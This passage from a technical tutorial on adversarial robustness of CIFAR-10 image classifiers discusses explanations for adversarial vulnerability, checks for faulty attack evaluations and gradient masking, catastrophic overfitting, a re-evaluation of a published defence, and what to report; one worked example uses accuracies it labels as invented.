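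Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, gives some independent support for the distinction between blind spots and fragile features. With this method, the share of successful images at 1/255 that scored below 0.01 fell from 23.1% to 0.5%, and accuracy under the targeted attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. The estimated budget for changing shared features stayed at 0.013. The method seems to remove many of the blind spots but leave the fragile features unchanged, which would be hard to explain if they were the same thing.

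**Overlapping features.** A newer proposal is that attacks exploit superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by assigning them overlapping directions. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many features a little and make the interference add up. This resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' sum over pixel values, except that the interference occurs inside the network and can build up from layer to layer.

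Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on toy models that represent 100 features with 20 units. Increasing the overlap between features generally made the models more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, they could test only the effect of adversarial training. More robust versions were easier to break down into separate features, which suggests less overlap. But nobody can yet measure the overlap in a real network directly, or change it to test how it affects robustness.

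*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) finds that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. In its synthetic models, the share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. To explain the mislabelled-image experiment, Gorton and Lewis propose that the perturbations carry overlapping combinations of useful features, so it is hard to distinguish superposition from fragile features by that experiment alone.

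### Observations that would separate the explanations

The easiest test needs no new training. It measures each image's margin, the L1 norm of its margin gradient and its minimum perturbation in several undefended and adversarially trained ResNets. Dividing the margins and gradients by the typical spread of each network's logits removes differences in scale. If near-tied logits are the main cause, the more robust networks should have larger margins after this rescaling. If large gradients are the main cause, the more robust networks should have similar or smaller margins, and their smaller gradient norms should account for their larger minimum perturbations. Seguin and colleagues' results suggest that large gradients are the main cause. The PGD-trained network in Dong and colleagues' benchmark has a median minimum perturbation about 15 times that of the ResNet-56, so if its margins are also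 smaller, its gradients would have to be more than 15 times smaller in the linear approximation.

Enlarging images by copying pixels adds inputs without adding patterns, so it can separate the effect of dimension from the effect of features. Vulnerability rose on enlarged CIFAR-10 images, which is evidence that fragile features are not the only cause. The copied pixels in a block are always identical in the training data, so training does little to reduce the network's sensitivity to differences between them. An attacker can use those differences even though they carry no information about the class. A useful follow-up would compare real 64-by-64 photographs with 32-by-32 versions enlarged to the same size. If only the number of inputs matters, networks trained on the two sets should have similar minimum perturbations. If fragile features also matter, the networks trained on the real photographs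 should be easier to attack, because fine detail gives them more faint patterns to learn.

The mislabelled-image experiment would be most informative at the budgets where an undefended ResNet loses its accuracy. One could train a new network on each of four equally sized sets of successful attacks, made at 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. Test accuracy well above 10% at 0.5/255 would mean that even the smallest successful perturbations contain patterns that generalise, and that Crawford and colleagues' scoring method had misclassified weak features as bugs. Accuracy near 10% at 0.5/255, rising at larger budgets, would support their view that attacks that succeed at the smallest budgets exploit flaws in one network's weights.

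## Checking that the measured accuracy is right

A successful attack produces an image that anyone can check, to confirm that the change is within the budget and that the network misclassifies it. If an attack fails, the cause could be a bug, a poor setting or a network that really is robust, and you can't tell which from the measured accuracy alone. Most mistakes therefore make a network look more robust than it is. The exceptions mostly break the rules of the test, for example by letting the attack exceed its budget.

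Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does. Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidelines because most proposed defences turned out to rest on incorrect or incomplete tests. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, report that 13 defences published after those guidelines were also less robust than claimed.

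### Seven checks

These checks are best run on all the test images at every budget, because carrying successful attacks forward from smaller budgets would hide some of the symptoms.

| Check | Symptom | Likely cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accuracy reaches zero at a very large budget | Correct answers remain at 128/255 or above | The attack has no usable gradient, or the code ignores the budget setting | Look for zero gradients, and confirm that the pixel changes grow with the budget |
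| 2. PGD accuracy never rises with the budget | A bump in the curve | A step size that doesn't suit every budget | Use a fixed fraction of ε |
| 3. PGD does at least as well as FGSM | PGD leaves more correct answers | A bad step size, or code that returns only the last image | Plot the loss at each step, and keep any image that succeeds |
| 4. Extra steps and restarts stop mattering | Accuracy drops when the steps double | The attack stops too early | Keep doubling until accuracy levels off |
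| 5. White-box attacks do at least as well as gradient-free and transfer attacks | Square or transferred images succeed where PGD fails | Gradient masking | Change the loss, or work around the layer that blocks the gradient |
| 6. Every image obeys the limits | A change above ε, or a pixel value outside 0 to 1 | Projection around the wrong image, or a budget in normalised units | Project around the original, and recheck saved images separately |
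| 7. An undefended ResNet is near zero at 8/255 | More than a few percent left under PGD | Any fault above that weakens the attack | Run the same code on a network with a known result |

**Very large budgets.** As explained earlier, true accuracy can't exceed 10% at a budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, and it must be zero at 1.0. Pintor and colleagues automate this check by attacking ten images with no limit on the perturbation. They ran it on six published defences, using APGD with two losses. The attacks failed on two to five of the ten images for five defences, and on all ten for the sixth.

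Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. The failures justify more testing, but an attack that gets stuck far from the original image hasn't necessarily missed an adversarial example within 8/255. On an undefended ResNet, an attack with no limit on perturbation size should succeed on every image.

True accuracy can't rise with the budget, so a rise under PGD always means that the attack missed some adversarial examples. A rise under FGSM may only mean that its single step overshot. Accuracy that stays flat above zero over a wide range of budgets is also suspicious, because Athalye and colleagues expect a much larger budget to give the attack a much higher success rate.

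If PGD lowers accuracy less than FGSM does, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss for a single image after each step. For an untargeted attack, the loss should mostly rise. If it jumps up and down, a smaller step size may help. If it is still rising at the end, the attack needs more steps.

The fault can also be in the library. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in Foolbox 3.3.3, CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0 and Torchattacks 3.2.6 returned the image from the last step, even when only an earlier one had fooled the network. In their test of a defence that randomly transforms its input, this lost a successful attack on 33% of the images.

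**Steps and restarts.** Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, and they recommend at least ten random starting points when checking whether restarts matter. Pintor and colleagues track the best loss so far and treat the attack as unfinished if 1% or more of the loss's total improvement came in the last ten steps.

This test revealed a faulty evaluation of several networks trained to make diverse predictions. The original attack took ten steps of 0.003, which total slightly less than the budget of 0.031, and reduced accuracy on 100 images to 48%. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to zero.

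**Attacks without the target's gradients.** In Dong and colleagues' tests of an ensemble of this type, NATTACK, which sees only class scores, fooled the ensemble more often than BIM did with full access to the weights. The accuracy measured under BIM was therefore too high. Mądry and colleagues' results for a wide undefended network show the same problem, since transferred images fooled it more often than white-box PGD did.

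Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks image by image, because two attacks with similar averages may succeed on different images. RobustBench flags a network for further testing if Square finds many errors that the gradient attacks missed. Croce and colleagues reran Square on the DenseNet with a discontinuous output, using 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. Testing with random noise takes less computation. If any of 10,000 random changes within the budget fools the network on an image where PGD failed, PGD needs fixing.

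Pintor and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 on an undefended Wide ResNet, and it misclassified all 100 images they tested. RobustBench's "Standard" network also falls to 0% accuracy and is easy to download, so you can use it to check your attack code. If your own ResNet keeps 8% accuracy but the same code reduces "Standard" to zero, the problem is probably in how you loaded or wrapped your checkpoint. If "Standard" also keeps several percent, the problem is probably in the attack.

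A defended network has no known correct accuracy to compare a measurement against, so Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test the attack instead. They modify the network slightly so that an adversarial example is certain to exist, then run the original attack to see whether it finds one. They found that the original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test, while stronger attacks that broke those defences passed it.

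### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients when they don't lead an attack towards the adversarial examples that exist. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which a defence can cause this:

- An operation such as rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, or numerical errors make the gradient wrong. The attacker can run the operation normally in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass.
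- The network behaves randomly, so one gradient reflects only one random draw. The attacker can average gradients over many draws.
- The defence repeats a long computation, and the gradient vanishes or explodes on the way back through it. The attacker can rewrite the problem to avoid differentiating through the repetition.

They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on one of these effects. Their adapted attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially.

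Masking can also happen by accident. If the code around an ordinary ResNet rounds its input to 8-bit values, the rounding blocks the gradient, and PGD barely moves beyond its random start. Very confident outputs can also block the gradient. Pintor and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier whose training pushed its softmax outputs to extremes. Its accuracy was 95% under PGD, but only 1% when the attack used the logits.

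Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, which overlap with the checks above: FGSM beats PGD, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, unlimited attacks fail, random sampling finds errors, or a larger budget doesn't help. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that these signs don't cover every case, so their absence doesn't prove that gradients are sound, although other researchers had begun to treat it as proof. Carlini and colleagues likewise expect some worthless defences to pass their own checklist.

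### Networks trained on one-step attacks

Training on FGSM images is popular because it is fast. In *FastAT Benchmark*, by Pan and Yao (2026), training a ResNet-18 this way took 33 minutes, compared with 116 for PGD training. But it can produce networks like the one Mądry and colleagues trained, which resisted FGSM and failed completely under PGD. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting, because accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero during training. In one run reported in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under PGD dropped at around the 13th pass through the data, just as accuracy under FGSM jumped.

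*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) contrasts the collapse with ordinary overfitting in adversarial training, where robust accuracy declines gradually. Mehouachi and Jabari trained a WideResNet-28-10 on one-step attacks and saw the collapse under an L-infinity budget of 8/255 but not under an L2 budget of 32/255. They attribute the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixel values. An L-infinity step moves every value by the full budget, including those whose gradients are tiny.

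*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracks a ResNet-18 through the collapse at short intervals. Over 100 batches of training images, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. FGSM no longer moved images towards errors, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Measured accuracy under PGD with only three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, so that attack didn't detect the problem.

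Researchers still disagree about the cause. Pan argues that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss. The loss varied by no more than 7.5% between an average of recent weights and the collapsed weights, but robust accuracy fell by 69 to 77% of its value. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern. This fits Mądry and colleagues' finding that their FGSM-trained network did better on FGSM images than on clean ones. Both accounts could be right, since one concerns how the weights move and the other what the network learns.

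Even fifty steps of PGD can miss a collapse. Pan and Yao trained a ResNet-18 three times with ELLE, a one-step method that encourages the loss to be locally linear. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the three runs' accuracy at 8/255. The last two columns are estimates of the individual results, assuming two runs were alike and the third collapsed.

| Attack | Reported accuracy (%) | Two similar runs | Third run |
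|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.74 ± 3.46 | 53 | 47 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 48.89 ± 5.98 | 52 | 42 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 47.19 ± 8.82 | 52 | 37 |
| AutoAttack | 32.46 ± 25.27 | 47 | 3 |

If that assumption is right, the third network looked only slightly worse than the others under ten-step PGD but had almost no robustness. Its accuracy was still falling as the number of steps increased, so doubling the steps would have exposed the problem without AutoAttack.

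### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed this defence in 2024. It copies the image at several resolutions, adds random noise and other random changes, and feeds all the copies to one network. Separate classifiers use the network's intermediate layers to score each class. A rule called CrossMax combines these scores by rescaling them and then taking the third-highest score for each class across the layers. Attacks on the defence also produced patterns that looked like the target class, which many researchers take as a sign of real robustness.

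In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and attacked it with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each row beginning with "plus" adds to the attack in the row above it.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 |
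| Plus building the images against a copy that averages the layers' scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 |
| Plus averaging each gradient over many random draws | 27.5 |
| Plus more steps, more draws and a margin loss | 11.3 |
| Combined with a similarly adapted APGD | 10.9 |

The largest single drop, from 54.0% to 32.6%, came from a transfer attack, which is the symptom in check 5. The copy without CrossMax gave more useful gradients than the real target. Plain PGD also beat AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps were more effective against the randomness. The original evaluation scored only 60% on a version of Zimmermann and colleagues' test. Standard checks would therefore have shown that the 62% was unreliable, although finding the 11% required an attack built for this defence. *On Adaptive Attacks* (2020) argues that such attacks can't be automated. RobustBench similarly excludes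 randomised networks because no standard attack is reliable on all of them.

The first version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy near zero, but it used the attack mentioned earlier. Fort found that this attack's changes built up from round to round and exceeded the budget. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and split their code into two scripts. One saves the adversarial images, and the other loads them, compares them with the originals and runs the unmodified defence.

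Fort maintains that the defence has meaningful robustness, and reports over 20% accuracy for a stronger version of the network on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Zhang and colleagues' corrected figure for their version is 13.6%. Both figures could be right because the networks differ, and both are far below the 47.9% measured under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 result comes from only 100 images, so its sampling error is about ±6 percentage points.

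### A worked diagnosis

The accuracies in this table are invented. They are for an undefended ResNet-18 with 92.0% clean accuracy on all 10,000 test images. PGD takes 50 steps from a random start.

| Budget (255ths) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 68.1 | 46.9 | 31.5 | 24.8 | 21.3 |
| PGD | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 6.5 |

The PGD attack seems to work. It lowers accuracy more than FGSM does at every budget, and accuracy under PGD never rises by more than 0.1 points (ten images) as the budget grows, which different random starts could explain. But these results aren't enough to conclude that the network fails almost immediately except on 650 images that no attack can break.

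The 6.5% accuracy at 8/255 is too high for an undefended ResNet, and the same accuracy at 0.5/255 looks too low. At such a small budget the loss is nearly linear, so FGSM and PGD should give similar accuracies, but they differ by more than 60 points. A weak attack would explain the high accuracy at 8/255 but not the low accuracy at 0.5/255.

Doubling the number of PGD steps to 100 leaves accuracy at 6.5%, so the attack has converged. Raising the budget to 128/255 also leaves it at 6.5%, so the images still classified correctly aren't an especially robust subset. With a budget of zero, PGD should return the original images and reproduce the clean accuracy of 92.0%, but accuracy is still 6.5%, which shows that the budget setting has no effect on the attack.

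Comparing the attacked images with the originals gives the value it uses instead. The largest change is 0.00784, or 2/255, in every column. In the code, the PGD function has a default budget of 2/255, and the loop passes each new budget to FGSM but not to PGD. After the fix, the results are:

| Budget (255ths) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, corrected | 64.9 | 39.3 | 6.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

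Before the fix, only the 2/255 column was right. The bug made the network look too weak at smaller budgets and too robust at larger ones. The faulty run passed check 3 because PGD beat FGSM at every budget, but the size of the gap at 0.5/255 suggested an error.

### What to report

Carlini and colleagues ask for the full threat model, every attack setting, the code and the exact network tested. For a pretrained CIFAR-10 ResNet, that means stating:

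- the checkpoint's source and version, its architecture, and its clean accuracy as measured in the same run
- the normalisation constants, any resizing inside the model, and whether the network was in evaluation mode
- which test images you used, how many, and how you counted those the network already got wrong
- the norm, every budget and its scale, and whether you rounded the attacked images to 8 bits
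- for each attack, the library version, loss, number of steps, step size, starting point, restarts and stopping rule, and whether it was targeted
- the random seeds, and the spread of results if you ran the attack more than once
- accuracy at every budget, including zero and one very large budget
- the largest pixel change and the lowest and highest pixel values at each budget
- the outcome of doubling the steps and of at least one gradient-free attack

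Publishing a file that records which attack succeeded on which image at each budget is also useful, because it lets others combine their results with yours. Pan and Yao's benchmark is a good model for what else to publish. It gives the mean and standard deviation over three stated seeds, and its code, configuration files and results are public. Replication from written descriptions alone is slow. When Athalye and colleagues re-examined the ICLR 2018 defences, rebuilding them took five times as long as testing their security.
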